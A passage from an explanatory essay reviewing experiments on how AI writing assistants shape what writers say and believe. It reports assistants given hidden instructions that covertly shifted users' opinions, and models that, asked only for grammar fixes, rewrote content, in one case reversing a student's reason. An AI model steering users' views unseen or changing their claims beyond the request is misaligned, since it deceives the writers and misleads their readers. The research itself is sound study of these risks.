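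Google ran into a more obvious case in 2018 while developing Smart Compose, which finishes sentences in Gmail. Reuters reported that when a company researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week", the program suggested "Do you want to meet him?" Google tried several corrections, then stopped Smart Compose from suggesting gendered pronouns. This was practical because writers can type a pronoun in a second, and the sentence is still their own if the software suggests nothing.

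Changing the suggestions doesn't necessarily change the stories people write. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) examined single-word suggestions in short stories and found that suggestions that went against gender stereotypes sometimes led to more stories that did too, but most stories were still stereotypical. Writers bring their own assumptions, so their text can still be slanted after a vendor removes the slant from its software.

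### From correcting words to supplying them

Microsoft introduced predictive text in Word in 2021, and according to Office Watch's *Text Predictions Now Off by Default in Word and Outlook* (2026), people could not turn it off at first. Microsoft switched it off by default in the newer versions of Outlook in July 2025, and in Word and the remaining versions of Outlook in September 2026. Customer feedback had shown that people generally preferred to type their own text. Microsoft's *Text predictions now off by default in Word and Outlook* presents the change as a way to reduce unwanted interruptions.

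People objected to the interruption, as they had with the early spelling checker. There is no sign that slant influenced Microsoft's decision to switch off the feature, which was also one of the easiest to ignore. A rewrite that replaces a whole paragraph interrupts less often but changes far more.

Language models correct many of the older tools' faults. They can usually tell "rolls" from "roles" and recognise that Vivek is a name and that a passage about pronouns needs the words "men and women". People will probably trust them more as a result, which is reasonable for spelling. But Galletta's students let the checker's flags guide where they looked. Someone who has learned that an assistant never misspells a word may also stop checking whether it has kept her meaning, even though accurate spelling is weak evidence that it has.

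The students could have found "rolls" by reading the letter, but no one can spot a dropped deadline by reading the rewrite alone. Such omissions are also harder for a vendor to fix. Microsoft could add missing names to its list, but a language model has no equivalent list of which complaints it keeps, so a vendor would have to test for a pattern again after each change of model.

The biggest difference between the older tools and language models is in what they contribute. Most corrections to spelling, commas and verbs leave the writer's claim alone, and the older tools changed content mainly by accident, as when one regression became several. Predictive text supplied some content, though usually only a word or a short phrase at a time, and constant suggestions reduced the number of unpredictable words in a 14-word caption by about one. A language model can supply an apology, the reason for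 a request or an offer to discuss other options. In the promotion-request experiment by Kadoma and colleagues, the assistant's text made up about half of the finished email.

Longer suggestions probably have more influence. Arnold and colleagues found that phrases affected content much more than single words did, and later work on language models suggests that paragraphs shift people's stated opinions more than shorter suggestions do. The small effects of older keyboards therefore probably underestimate the effects of today's assistants. Those earlier findings also don't show whether people come to believe the suggestions they accept, a question that larger experiments such as *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* examine.

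## Do slanted suggestions change what writers think?

Researchers have built writing assistants whose suggestions favor one opinion, then surveyed people who had written with them. A writer can later correct a slant in her text, but she has no reason to if the suggestions have also changed her mind.

### An assistant with a view on social media

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) was the first large demonstration that slanted suggestions can change what writers think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 American adults to reply to a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which continued their sentences in grey text whenever they paused. Half of these people saw suggestions that social media is good for society, and the other half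 saw suggestions that it is bad.

The researchers needed two hidden instructions to slant the model's suggestions. The first came before the participant's text and told the model to explain why social media was good, or why it was bad. But when a participant argued strongly for the other side, the suggestions started to support the participant's view, so the researchers added a reminder just before the latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

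Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence of the finished posts. People who wrote alone called social media good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the view its suggestions favoured. Convenience explains some of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But people who took four to six minutes also leaned towards the suggested view, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

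Participants took the survey after writing, and the researchers delayed its main question to make the link less obvious. Of those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had praised it. On average, the favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random person from the favourable group would have a higher opinion of social media than a random person who wrote alone about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect. The effect on the posts was about 0.5 standard deviations, much larger than the effect on opinions.

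Few participants noticed the slant. Among those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions, which makes it less likely that people were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

The study's main weakness is that Jakesch and colleagues did not measure opinions before the task. They worried that stating a view would commit people to it, so they asked participants at the end what they had thought beforehand. Even these recollections leaned slightly towards the assistant's side.

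### Nearly half a point

A larger study fixed this problem. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the social media experiment, published *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* in *Science Advances*. (An earlier version was titled *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*.) The paper reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total.

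*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. The control group wrote without help. A second group wrote with autocomplete from GPT-3.5, which suggested about 24 words at a time in favour of testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete.

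Afterwards everyone rated their opinion on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure". The question was mixed in with others on unrelated topics. People who had used the autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. That is about the shift you would get if almost half of them moved one step, for example from "not sure" towards "yes", and the rest didn't change their answer.

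The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete, so new information alone cannot explain the shift, but the comparison doesn't show what else contributes. Autocomplete presents one argument at a time, at the cursor, when the writer has paused and is looking for something to say. People can skim a list, and some of the difference may be because they read it less carefully.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too. This weakens the sceptic's advice to ignore suggestions one dislikes. But these people were not a random group. In the social media experiment, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same happened here, those who accepted nothing probably started out more opposed to testing than the control group, and the comparison understates their shift. The comparison overstates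 their shift if they were mostly confident supporters of testing who needed no help.

In the other experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, made liberal or conservative suggestions depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people with the assistant moved towards its position, while those of the control group did not.

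The researchers also told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The researchers had expected the warning to work because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation, and most people in the testing experiment had not recognised the bias. Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News.

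This result is evidence against relying on labels. Fisher and colleagues conceded that a slanted reply can influence people even when labeled, and in this study a direct warning made no measurable difference. Williams-Ceci wonders whether the warning needs to appear beside each biased suggestion as the person writes. That might work better, but a vendor able to identify slanted suggestions could stop making them instead of adding warnings.

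### Reading before thinking

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined how slanted suggestions lead to changes of opinion. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then immediately played back each session and asked what the person had been thinking at each point. They also analysed the keystroke records of 1,291 people from the 2023 experiment. This analysis examines the earlier experiment more closely but does not independently replicate it.

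Writers usually start by searching their own memories. One person, for instance, had been about to describe how his wife lost friends over politics on social media. But the suggestions appeared when a writer paused for a second or two, often while the writer was deciding what to say. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant said. He began typing fast to keep the assistant from interrupting him.

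Most people asked themselves whether they agreed with a suggestion, which is a much easier test to pass than whether they would have said it themselves. One man had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Fake news and harassment are real problems, but he had not intended to write about them. Another participant read the first four suggestions in full and then began accepting later ones without reading to the end.

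People often reworded the suggestions they accepted or added examples from their own lives, but they usually kept the underlying point. Some rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, so the suggestion still determined their topic. Nearly all felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked. This gave them some control, but not over which ideas the assistant raised or which of their own ideas they never got round to.

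The keystroke records support these accounts. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. If the control group's pauses had triggered suggestions in the same way, the suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds, so people with an assistant probably spent at least 40 seconds evaluating what it suggested.

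Bhat and colleagues sorted the text into 20 topics. The two assistants emphasised different topics, and each group's posts reflected its assistant's emphasis. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in that group's posts. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it as people who saw none. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when the analysis counted only words people had typed themselves.

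Those odds probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because autocomplete bases its suggestions on the draft. A person already writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. The difference in topics between the two groups is stronger evidence, since the assistants were randomly assigned. It also helps explain how people who accepted no suggestions could still change their minds. A writer can reject every suggestion about the benefits of testing and still spend her essay thinking about those benefits.

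### Three explanations for the shift

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify why opinions moved, and mentioned three possibilities from older research on writing and attitudes. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | Why the opinion moves | Who should move most | What should happen when people learn of the slant afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | The writer has argued for something she doesn't believe, feels uncomfortable, and adjusts her opinion to match | People who disagreed with the assistant but used its text | The shift shrinks, because she can blame the software for what she wrote |
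| Self-perception | The writer has no firm opinion and infers one from what she has written | People with weak opinions who used a lot of the text | The shift shrinks, because she can discount the sentences that were not hers |
| Biased scanning | The suggestions bring one side's arguments to mind, and those arguments are still there when she gives her opinion | Anyone who read the suggestions closely | Little changes, because the arguments are still in her mind |

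Biased scanning fits the 2026 results best. It predicts a shift even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, and it predicts that telling people about the slant will have little effect. It doesn't explain as well why the list of arguments had a weaker effect, since the list should also have brought one side to mind. People may have paid less attention to the list, or they may be more easily persuaded by arguments they have worked on themselves. The second explanation would also fit the interviews, in which writers added their own examples to the assistant's points.

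The other two explanations are still possible. A person who reads the suggestions but accepts none may still write a more favourable essay because of them, then infer her opinion from it. Learning about the slant would not help her much, since she typed every sentence herself.

Jakesch and colleagues considered two further explanations for their results. Participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas if good arguments had persuaded them, the posts should have shifted gradually as they read more of those arguments. Participants' comments also gave little sign that they had gone along with the assistant out of politeness, as they would with a coworker.

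Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If dissonance or self-perception is responsible, clearly marking the machine's words in the finished text could help, since the writer could see which opinions were not originally hers. If biased scanning is responsible, it would be better for her to note her main points before the assistant offers anything, or to see an argument from the other side. Naaman already uses AI only after he has written down his own thoughts. A researcher could easily test the second remedy by asking half the participants to list three opposing arguments just before the survey. If biased scanning is responsible, their opinions should shift less than those of the other participants.

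### From a planted slant to an ordinary one

These experiments are direct evidence that someone can deliberately change people's opinions by telling an assistant to take a side. The instruction was a line or two that the participants never saw, and a software vendor, or sometimes an employer, could add one like it.

The experiment is weaker evidence about assistants that nobody has told to take a side. Until the researchers prevented it, GPT-3's suggestions tended to match the views of participants who argued strongly. Ordinary autocomplete may therefore reinforce a writer's views more often than it challenges them.

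The best test of models that weren't told to argue for a side involved conversation. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before giving an opinion on each proposal, participants either chatted with a model for three minutes or went straight to the question. For each topic, the researchers picked models whose survey answers leaned furthest left or right. Some were told to argue for that side, and others only to stay on the topic and behave naturally.

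Models told to argue for a side moved opinions towards it by 10.6 percentage points more than models left to behave naturally. The natural conversations had an estimated effect of -0.2 points. This result rules out even the smallest effect that the researchers had registered as meaningful before collecting the data.

But the threshold was fairly high, at about 4 percentage points by a rough conversion using the study's other results. By the same conversion, the data are consistent with natural conversations moving people up to 1.4 points towards the model's side, or a little further away from it. A one-point shift would be trivial for one person but could matter if millions of people moved the same way.

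Autocomplete also differs from chat in that its suggestions appear inside the writer's unfinished sentence rather than in a separate window. The comparison with the list of arguments suggests that this placement adds to their effect on writers' views. Much of what chatbots write about politics may also be too neutral to persuade anyone. When Aldahoul and colleagues put 883 real political questions to several models, a panel of other models classed between 64% and 81% of each model's answers as neutral, though the panel often disagreed.

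Research on unmodified writing assistants has mostly not measured whether they change writers' opinions. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that heavy users wrote more neutral essays, and *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examined how writers come across to readers. Neither shows what the writers believed afterwards. The most useful experiment would give people an ordinary autocomplete for a few weeks and compare how their opinions changed with how opinions changed among people who wrote without it, but no one seems to have published one. No independent team has yet repeated the experiments with slanted autocomplete.

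The topics studied are another reason for caution, because few people write about fracking at work. The warehouse worker's opinion about her Saturdays, which she formed after losing three of them, is more typical. Participants in the interviews often rejected suggestions that did not match their own experience, so she may be harder to influence than someone with a vague view on genetically modified crops. But if she reads sentences about flexibility and other options every week, biased scanning implies that she will think more about those and less about her lost weekends. No experiment has tested this kind of slant, although an office assistant is more likely to have it than any other kind.

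The writers also had little at stake. Participants in the social media experiment earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, and their posts would not appear under their names in front of colleagues. People might read suggestions more carefully in a letter to their manager and less carefully in their thirtieth email of the day. The models used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are several generations behind those in current office software, which can write more convincing arguments and fit them better to the draft.

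Nobody knows how long the shift lasts, because the experiments measured opinions soon after the writing. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a study of another kind of AI persuasion, gives a rough idea of how long it could last. Ten days after people talked with an AI that challenged a misconception, their belief in it was 29 points lower than that of people who had had a neutral AI conversation. After two months, it was still 20 points lower. Compared with people who had read a textbook, their belief was 12 points lower after ten days and 8 points lower after two months, and the 8-point difference could be due to chance.

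Those conversations were meant to correct a factual mistake, and their effect may last longer than that of a nudge the writer never noticed. Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of one conversation to fade within days or weeks, as a campaign advertisement's usually does. They add that people return to the same assistant repeatedly, which could renew a small shift before it disappears.

### Why half a point can't be multiplied by the number of users

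It is tempting to take the half-point shift, apply it to the hundreds of millions of people who have an assistant, and conclude that public opinion will move by half a point. The earlier example of a million writers shows why a shared shift would matter, but not how large it would be. To get from the experiment to a population, one would have to multiply the measured effect by at least six numbers that nobody has measured. The values here are guesses, meant only to show how much depends on them:

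| Missing quantity | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population that writes about the issue with an assistant | 2% | 30% |
| Strength of an ordinary slant compared with the planted one | 10% | 50% |
| Share of the shift left after assistants with opposite slants cancel out | 50% | 100% |
| Share of the shift that lasts until it matters, such as on election day | 20% | 70% |
| Multiplier for repeated use | 1 | 3 |
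| Multiplier for influence on the people who read the text | 1 | 2 |

Taking "nearly half a point" as 0.45, the low guesses give:

0.45 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 1 × 1 = 0.00009 points

The high guesses give:

0.45 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 1.00 × 0.70 × 3 × 2 = 0.28 points

The high estimate is about 3,000 times the low one and would be a major change in public opinion, while the low estimate is far too small to detect in any survey. If ordinary assistants have no effect on opinions, as the natural conversations suggest, the second row is zero, which makes the final estimate zero.

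The last row can also make a shift smaller. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, model people who read one another's posts after an AI has edited them. An opinion is a number x between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). The edit changes it to:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here ν is the position the AI pulls towards, and m is how much of the original opinion survives. In each round, everyone forms a new opinion by taking a weighted average of their starting opinion and the edited opinions they read. The starting opinion gets weight λ, which measures how stubborn people are, and the edited opinions get weight 1 − λ.

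If everyone starts with the same opinion x₀ and is equally stubborn, their opinions eventually settle at:

x = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − (1 − λ)m]

Suppose everyone starts undecided, at 0.5, and the AI pulls towards 0.7 with m = 0.9. A single edit moves a post from 0.50 to 0.52. If people are stubborn (λ = 0.6), opinions settle at about 0.51, a smaller shift than the edit made to the post. If they are easily influenced (λ = 0.1), opinions settle at about 0.59, a shift nearly five times as large as the edit's. People in this model change their minds only by reading, so any effect of writing with the assistant would add to these shifts. The model also assumes that readers take the edited text at face value and, in this simple version, that everyone's posts go through the same AI.

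A changed opinion on an issue does not always change a vote. Naaman told Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the outcome of an election. That is a fair point about close elections, but those people would have to write about an issue with a slanted assistant, change their minds, hold the new view until election day, and care enough about the issue to switch candidates. If one in 50 people who wrote with such an assistant did all this, and nobody switched the other way, it would take a million writers to change 20,000 votes. If only one in 500 did, it would take ten million, roughly the state's entire adult population.

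## Do ordinary assistants change what a text says about its writer?

An assistant can misrepresent a writer without changing her mind. In the autocomplete experiments, researchers told the model which side to take. Ordinary assistants get no such instruction, but readers still judge from a writer's words how sure, angry and well educated she is. If software supplied many of those words, readers may misjudge her even though nobody meant to mislead them.

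### One writer, two paragraphs

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, by Paul Röttger and colleagues, reports the largest test of this question, with 2,939 British writers and nearly 20,000 readers across five studies. In the main study, 1,501 writers each gave their opinions on three political propositions drawn at random from a list of 100. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

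The researchers then picked a model at random (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) and gave it either the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph, also chosen at random. The model wrote its own paragraph from that input, and the writer could edit it until it reflected her opinion. Finally, she chose which of the two paragraphs she would rather use to explain her view to someone.

Writers edited only 23% of the AI drafts, and most edits were minor. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Convenience can't explain this preference, because they had already written their own version. In about half of these cases, they said the AI version reflected their opinion better.

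Separate readers then rated the paragraphs and their authors on 29 dimensions, covering political opinion, writing quality, personality, emotions and demographics. About ten readers rated each paragraph, and the researchers did not mention AI to them.

Each writer supplied both paragraphs, on the same proposition, so her politics, education and knowledge were the same in both. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't would have mixed up the effects of the software with differences between the two groups. The AI version included the writer's edits. The main analysis left out the 16% of cases in which she preferred her own paragraph, since she would probably not have sent the AI version. It therefore measures the assistant's effect on text that writers were willing to use.

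### What readers concluded about the writers

The assistants changed readers' impressions on all 29 dimensions. With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. They also seemed friendlier (+4.5), more optimistic (+9.6) and less angry (−3.7). Their paragraphs seemed clearer, more relevant and much more informative (+23.4).

Readers also took the writers for more privileged people when they read the AI versions. The odds of placing a writer in a higher education band were 5.3 times as high, the odds of placing her in a higher income band were 4.4 times as high, and the odds of taking her for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high. If half of readers took her for a native speaker after reading her own paragraph, roughly 80% would do so after reading the AI version.

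Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that the impressions were less accurate when the writers used AI. This counts against the hope that an assistant helps people who write poorly to come across as they really are.

The AI versions also made the writers seem more alike. Ratings of their confidence had a standard deviation of 24.1 points for their own paragraphs and 20.5 for the AI versions. People whose own writing seemed unconfident gained about 18 points, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than three. Some of the difference in gains may be an artefact, since a paragraph that scored low partly because it drew harsh readers would tend to score higher with new ones. That would not explain the narrower overall spread.

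The less a writer gave the model, the more it changed how she came across. Across the twenty 100-point scales, the average change was about 10 points when the model received only a rating or bullet points, 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" her full paragraph, and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" it. Pressing a rewrite button on a finished email therefore falls at the lower end of this range. The three models had almost identical averages, between 8.6 and 8.8, so switching suppliers in Copilot would probably not reduce the change much.

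A smaller experiment seems to show the opposite effect on extremity. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and found that heavy users of a chatbot wrote more neutral essays than people without one. One likely reason for the difference is that Röttger's models always received the writer's position, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for an essay may never state one. A model may sharpen an opinion it is given but hedge when it isn't given one. The heavy users had also chosen to rely on the chatbot, so they may have cared less about the question to begin with.

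Neither experiment tested workplace complaints. Like the political paragraphs, the warehouse worker's rewritten email was friendlier and less angry, but it stated her case more weakly. Röttger and colleagues caution that the effects may differ in professional writing, where people may also check a draft more carefully because more is at stake.

### Trust and persuasion

In a follow-up study, 802 new readers played a game with real money. Each had 20 pence per round and could give some of it to the writer of a paragraph. Readers understood that the writer would receive three times that amount and could send some back, so a larger gift meant more trust. Readers gave 1.56 pence more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs.

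Another 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved their ratings 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones did. A reader's opinion can therefore shift even if the writer's does not.

Both effects were larger in the pairs of paragraphs where the assistant had changed readers' impressions most. In those pairs, the AI version earned 2.5 pence more trust and moved opinions 2.9 points further. Where the assistant had changed impressions little, the AI version earned only 0.6 pence more and was not detectably more persuasive.

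Röttger and colleagues suggest that these effects come from distortion rather than from AI assistance in general. But they could not assign distortion at random. They picked the pairs with the largest and smallest differences in ratings, and the differences tended to be largest where the writer's own paragraph was weak. Readers may simply have trusted a good paragraph more than a poor one. The result for AI-assisted text overall doesn't have this problem, because it compares paragraphs by the same writers.

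### A remedy that writers liked less

Writers welcomed some of these changes and disliked others. The researchers asked them how acceptable each kind would be, on a scale where 50 means ambivalent:

| Effect of the assistant | Change in readers' ratings | Writers' acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Writing seems clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| Writing seems more informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Writing seems more relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
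| Writer seems more politically extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

The researchers also tested whether writers accepted drafts that made them seem more extreme because they did not know this could happen. Of 669 new writers, some saw a pop-up notice before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. Depending on the group, the notice described the changes people liked, the ones they disliked, or both. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited the draft or preferred it.

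The researchers then tried to change the drafts themselves, with 769 more writers. All the models now worked from bullet points, which had produced the strongest polarising effect in the main study. Without a remedy, the assistant made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Adding a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position reduced this to 6.2 points, but the difference could be due to chance.

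A more elaborate method worked. The researchers trained two reward models, which are models that predict how people will rate something. One predicted how readers would place an AI draft on the 100-point opinion scale. The other used the writer's bullet points to predict how they would place her own paragraph. The assistant then produced ten drafts, and the system gave each a penalty based on how much further from the midpoint, or how much closer to it, the draft would seem:

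penalty = 0.688 × points too extreme, or 0.448 × points too moderate

Each weight is the share of writers who had objected to that kind of change. Suppose the writer's own paragraph would score 70, which is 20 points above the midpoint. A draft that scores 80 is 10 points too extreme, so its penalty is 6.9. A draft that scores 58 is 12 points too moderate, so its penalty is 5.4. The system would choose the second draft, although it is further from the writer's position, because more people mind seeming too extreme than too moderate.

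Choosing among drafts in this way cut the polarising effect by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI text to their own in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The usual boost to writers' apparent confidence and clarity was also about 27% smaller with the chosen drafts. Writers wanted to seem confident without seeming extreme, but the system could not fully separate the two, because people who seem less extreme also tend to seem less sure and less clear.

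For every 1,000 drafts, about 100 fewer writers would prefer the assistant's version to their own. So a vendor that tests both systems and keeps the more popular one will keep the one that makes people seem more extreme. The writer enjoys the polish, but a more polarised debate mostly harms other people, whom the vendor's test doesn't count. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to train less distorting assistants unless someone resolves this trade-off.

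Office customers rarely leave over an assistant's manner, so the vendor may lose less business than one would expect from the 10-point drop. The vendor could therefore adopt the less distorting system, but it has no reason to unless customers or regulators ask for it.

Other remedies may have fewer drawbacks. When the AI worked from the writer's full paragraph instead of her bullet points, readers' impressions changed about half as much on average, so an assistant could encourage people to write a rough draft first. The pop-up notices described only what AI tends to do. A note on a specific change, such as "This version removes 'perhaps' from your conclusion", might work better because the writer could act on it at once, though the studies did not test this.

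### Indian writers and American suggestions

An assistant can also make a writer's culture less visible in her text without anyone intending it. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Each participant wrote three short texts in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a fourth asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half of them had autocomplete from GPT-4o, which offered up to ten words at a time. The researchers gave the model the topic but no instruction to favour any culture. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

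The researchers represented each text as an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that similar texts had similar lists. They measured how closely two lists matched using cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. With AI, Indian writers moved further towards the Americans' unaided style than American writers did towards the Indians', though both effects were small.

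Of the four tasks, the leave request is the closest to office work. When people wrote the email without AI, a simple program correctly identified the writer as Indian or American 83% of the time. With AI, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "Indian". These figures come from one email per person, so they are imprecise, but the fall is large. Across all four tasks, the assistant reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both groups, so better grammar alone doesn't explain why the texts became more alike.

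The content became more generic too. An Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali and setting off crackers over four days. Another, writing with AI, also mentioned lamps and fireworks but ended by describing a time "filled with happiness and warmth". Different people wrote these, so the contrast is only an illustration. There is little sign that the assistant changed which festival people chose. Christmas was the favourite of 3 of the 24 Indians without AI and 5 of the 36 with it.

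The assistant also saved time. Indians finished a task in about 180 seconds with it and 278 without, a 35% reduction, compared with 30% for Americans. But the Indians accepted more suggestions, had to modify them in more of their tasks, and gained less speed from each one.

For someone writing in a second language, the same edit can bring both a benefit and a loss. An engineer in Pune may be glad if a client in Ohio can't tell where she learned English, especially if clients have treated her as less competent because of it. Röttger's results suggest that an assistant can hide this, since readers were much more likely to take AI-assisted writers for native speakers. But she may still want her wedding speech to sound like her, and an assistant that makes her writing sound American by default doesn't prompt her to choose.

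### Showing people an AI's values

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested whether people use fewer suggestions when they think of the assistant as having values of its own. They gave similar writing tasks to 149 Indian and American participants. They also asked GPT-4o 15 questions from an international survey of values and displayed its answers as bar charts, which included its ratings of the importance of family, work and religion. Three groups saw the charts before writing, and participants in one of these groups also saw their own answers. A fourth group saw no charts.

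The researchers measured reliance, the share of characters in the finished text that came from the assistant. It was 36% in the group without charts and on average about 20% lower in the three groups that saw them. Most of that difference came from one group, whose reliance was about a third lower, at 24%. The differences for the other two groups were not statistically significant.

The successful group also answered questions about its own values after writing, while everyone else, including the group without charts, answered them before. Thinking about those questions may have affected how people wrote. The cleanest comparison is between two groups that answered the questions first, only one of which then saw the AI's values alone. Those groups did not differ significantly. The finding is promising but needs to be repeated with everyone answering the questions at the same point.

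If Gao and colleagues' result holds up, it can be consistent with the experiments in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*), in which warnings failed. Those experiments measured what people believed, while Gao and colleagues measured how much of the assistant's text people kept. A writer can reject a suggestion and still be influenced by its argument, as the people who accepted no autocomplete suggestions seem to have been.

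The charts are harder to reconcile with Röttger's pop-up notices, because both studies looked at how much AI text people were willing to keep. Differences in the task may explain the different results. Gao's participants saw a few words at a time while they were still writing, so they could easily type their own, whereas Röttger's participants were given a polished paragraph that took extra work to change.

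The charts didn't seem to help much with the leave request. In every group, most people gave a vague reason such as "family emergency" or "personal matters", and only 16% of the emails were specific. People may have been vague partly out of tact, since few want to tell their boss everything.

### Asking for grammar and getting a new claim

A cautious writer might write her own draft and ask an assistant only for corrections. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had revised a first draft after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and asked for edits ranging from a general revision to grammar fixes alone.

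One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed the first phrase to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed "perhaps" from the second. The edit states the student's conclusion more firmly but reverses the reason for it, so the argument makes little sense.

That is one example, but the models made large changes throughout. Even when asked to make only minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%. Their revisions also changed the essays in various ways, whereas the models' revisions made them more alike.

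The expert comments often concerned content, so a model asked to fix only grammar had somewhat mixed instructions. This probably isn't the main cause, because the researchers report that the comments helped limit how alike the essays became. Newer or larger models may follow a narrow request more strictly. A vendor could also keep edits narrow by showing each correction separately, as a spelling checker does, so that the writer sees "perks" change to "drawbacks" before she accepts it.

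*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more reassuring result about meaning. The researchers had three older models polish thousands of human texts. In 87% of cases, the cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite was above 0.95, so they concluded that the core content had survived. But a score for a whole text is a poor test of individual claims, because an essay with one reversed reason, or an email with one missing deadline, can still be very similar to the original.

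### Is everyday writing becoming more alike?

Sourati and colleagues also looked for changes in writing outside the laboratory. They analysed about 318,000 stories from Reddit, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer science abstracts, the oldest from 2018 and the newest from late 2024. For each month, they measured how much the texts varied in complexity. After ChatGPT's release, variation declined in all three collections.

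Variation among the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, but it fell nearly three times as fast afterwards. On Reddit and in the abstracts, months with more AI-written text tended to precede months with less variation. The news articles showed no such link, perhaps because editors already enforce a house style. These are correlations, and other things changed in those years too. The rewriting experiment supports a causal role for AI, since polishing the stories and abstracts with it usually reduced their variation in complexity, though one model increased it when asked to fix grammar in the abstracts.

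Sourati and colleagues trained software to guess authors' traits from their original texts, then applied it to the polished versions. The guesses became less accurate and leaned towards older, male and Democratic authors. Software may respond to different cues from human readers, so this result complements Röttger's but does not replicate it.

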